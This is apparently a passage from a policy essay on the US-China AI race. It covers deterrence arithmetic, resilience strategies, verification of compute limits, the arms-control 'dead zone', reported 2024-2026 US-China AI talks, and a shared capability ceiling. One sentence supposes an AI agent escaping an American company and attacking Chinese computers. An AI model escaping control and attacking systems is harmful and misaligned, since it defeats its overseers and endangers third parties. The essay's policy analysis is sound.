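Suppose a successful attack on American AI would be worth 50 to the laggard and has a 60% chance of working. Carrying it out costs 5, and there is a 30% chance of retaliation that costs another 40. The attack is then worth 30 − 5 − 12, or 13. If peace is worth 10, the laggard attacks. America could prevent this in any of three ways:

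- cut the attack's chance of success to 50%, which lowers its value to 8
- raise the chance of retaliation to 40%, which lowers its value to 9
- make peace worth 15

Denial requires the leader to make sacrifices in advance, often in efficiency, and the attacker can still pick whatever the leader has left unprotected. Punishment uses the armed forces America already has, but the threat has to be believable, and America has to know whom to punish. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own data centres to destroy the leader's.

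Mueller thinks desperation can make a reckless attack look reasonable, as it did to Japan in 1941. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same, so his proposals include rewards such as joint AI projects and exchanges of technology. These rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Reassurance takes time, however, because a state's reputation changes slowly and rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

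The three strategies can also undermine one another. America can't both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure China. If it shares technology, China may be less suspicious but better able to attack. Mueller therefore favours steps with few such side effects, including backup facilities and better ways to trace cyberattacks. He also advises a leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. The American government would struggle to follow that advice, because AI companies attract investment by describing their technology as revolutionary.

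Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy centres on resilience and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and is meant to leave governments with as many options as possible whatever course AI takes. If each country could withstand the other's advances, premise 2 would be much weaker, because a lead would no longer let either overcome the other's defences. If only the leader could make these preparations, it would be safe from sabotage while the laggard remained exposed. Because the strategy does not change the pace of AI development, it does little about loss of control.

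Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence about those projects, prepare their societies for AI-driven attacks and accidents, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. He accepts that the promises would do little on their own because the two countries trust each other so little. His plan suits two states at similar levels of AI development better than it suits a state that has already fallen far behind.

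### What checking a limit on AI would require

If the laggard doesn't trust the leader's intentions, a deal could limit the leader's AI instead. Such a limit would weaken premise 1, because racing could no longer produce a large lead. It would also weaken premise 4, because the laggard would rely on inspections rather than promises. The laggard would have to know that the visible AI projects were keeping to the limit and that there were no hidden ones.

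Inspectors could begin by recording each advanced chip when it left the factory, tracking it to a data centre and checking at random times whether it was still there. Small gaps could be serious. If a country had ten million such chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough to fill a very large data centre.

Inspectors who knew where the chips were would still have to find out whether a data centre was using them to serve customers or to train a new model, and how capable that model was. Patell and Guest discuss chips that could enforce some limits themselves, but the technology might take several years to develop.

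Secret projects are the hardest to rule out. Suppose satellite images, electricity records, sales records and informants each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre within a year. If these sources are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 94%. But if the project needs only four months and the risk of exposure is constant over time, the chance falls to about 60%. Faster AI progress therefore makes cheating both more rewarding and harder to catch.

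### The arms-control "dead zone"

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that such limits can work. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, or when the technology is confined to a few places. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks, ships or industry.

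Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart because the same model can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of drones. Companies and armies also use AI throughout their work, so an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Each side may therefore prefer no agreement to an effective one. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control.

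Verification researchers reply that inspectors may not need to see everything. In *Verifying international agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose several largely independent checks, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A device might confirm that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the model or its data. This is a good answer in principle to the worry about secrets, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools, and no state will trust its survival to an untested device that its rival has strong reasons to defeat.

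Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and isolated networks, and require them to explain their decisions. Policy has separated two uses of a technology before. In the 1960s, America and the Soviet Union deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, the missiles were in remote underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

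The cartel would share military AI only with countries that adopted its standards. Companies might join because governments are valuable customers, or because they fear exclusion. America's chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because companies outside the treaty could have lost $600 million a year.

A state could cheat here too, by leaving the watermark out of a secret weapon and calling the system civilian. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if a secret advantage would be short-lived and fairly small, and if the rules don't expose companies' secrets. They also assume that no state will gain a decisive advantage by reaching AGI first. The cartel might therefore ease the suspicion in premise 3 during an ordinary arms race, but it offers little protection if premises 1 and 2 are true.

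### What America and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House's written statement and reports that China's official summary made the same point. China had not taken this position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

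Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026. After they met in Beijing in May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The presidents met again in Washington in late September. A White House fact sheet lists a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's government also announced the channel and the November dialogue, and said the countries would sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

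If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. The channel makes an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't reduce America's lead or clarify its intentions.

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he wasn't looking to open up American AI. He also put the American lead over China at a year or more, which is longer than most estimates, whereas a leader following Mueller's advice would have claimed less.

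On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that Bessent then told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but repeated that whoever wins at AI wins, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

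Press reports of this military agreement rest on Bessent's interview, not a published document. China's official news agency quoted Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Even a binding agreement would not remove the main fear, because a human could still order a disarming strike.

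Further progress may be slow for bureaucratic reasons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American government bodies with some role in overseeing advanced AI, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models or for holding talks with China, and finds a similar problem in Beijing. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

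### A shared ceiling on capability

The reported agreements between America and China set no limit on how capable their AI may become. Amodei's plan would limit how fast AI improves, beginning with companies in democracies. A treaty could instead cap AI capability in both countries, and raise the cap only for companies that had shown their safeguards were adequate.

Such a ceiling would need a measure of capability that inspectors could check without learning how a company had built its model. The measure would also have to cover every dangerous ability. Otherwise a company could stay within the limit while its AI became much better at hacking or weapons research.

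Even a good measure would not settle who has to obey the limit. If only American companies stopped there, Chinese companies could overtake them. If both countries' companies stopped, America's lead would shrink. Suppose American companies reached the limit seven months before Chinese ones, then needed nine months to prove that their safeguards were adequate. Chinese companies would reach it two months before the Americans could move on. Letting China catch up this way would do more to calm Beijing than any promise of restraint, but Washington would have to give up the lead that Trump has said he means to keep.
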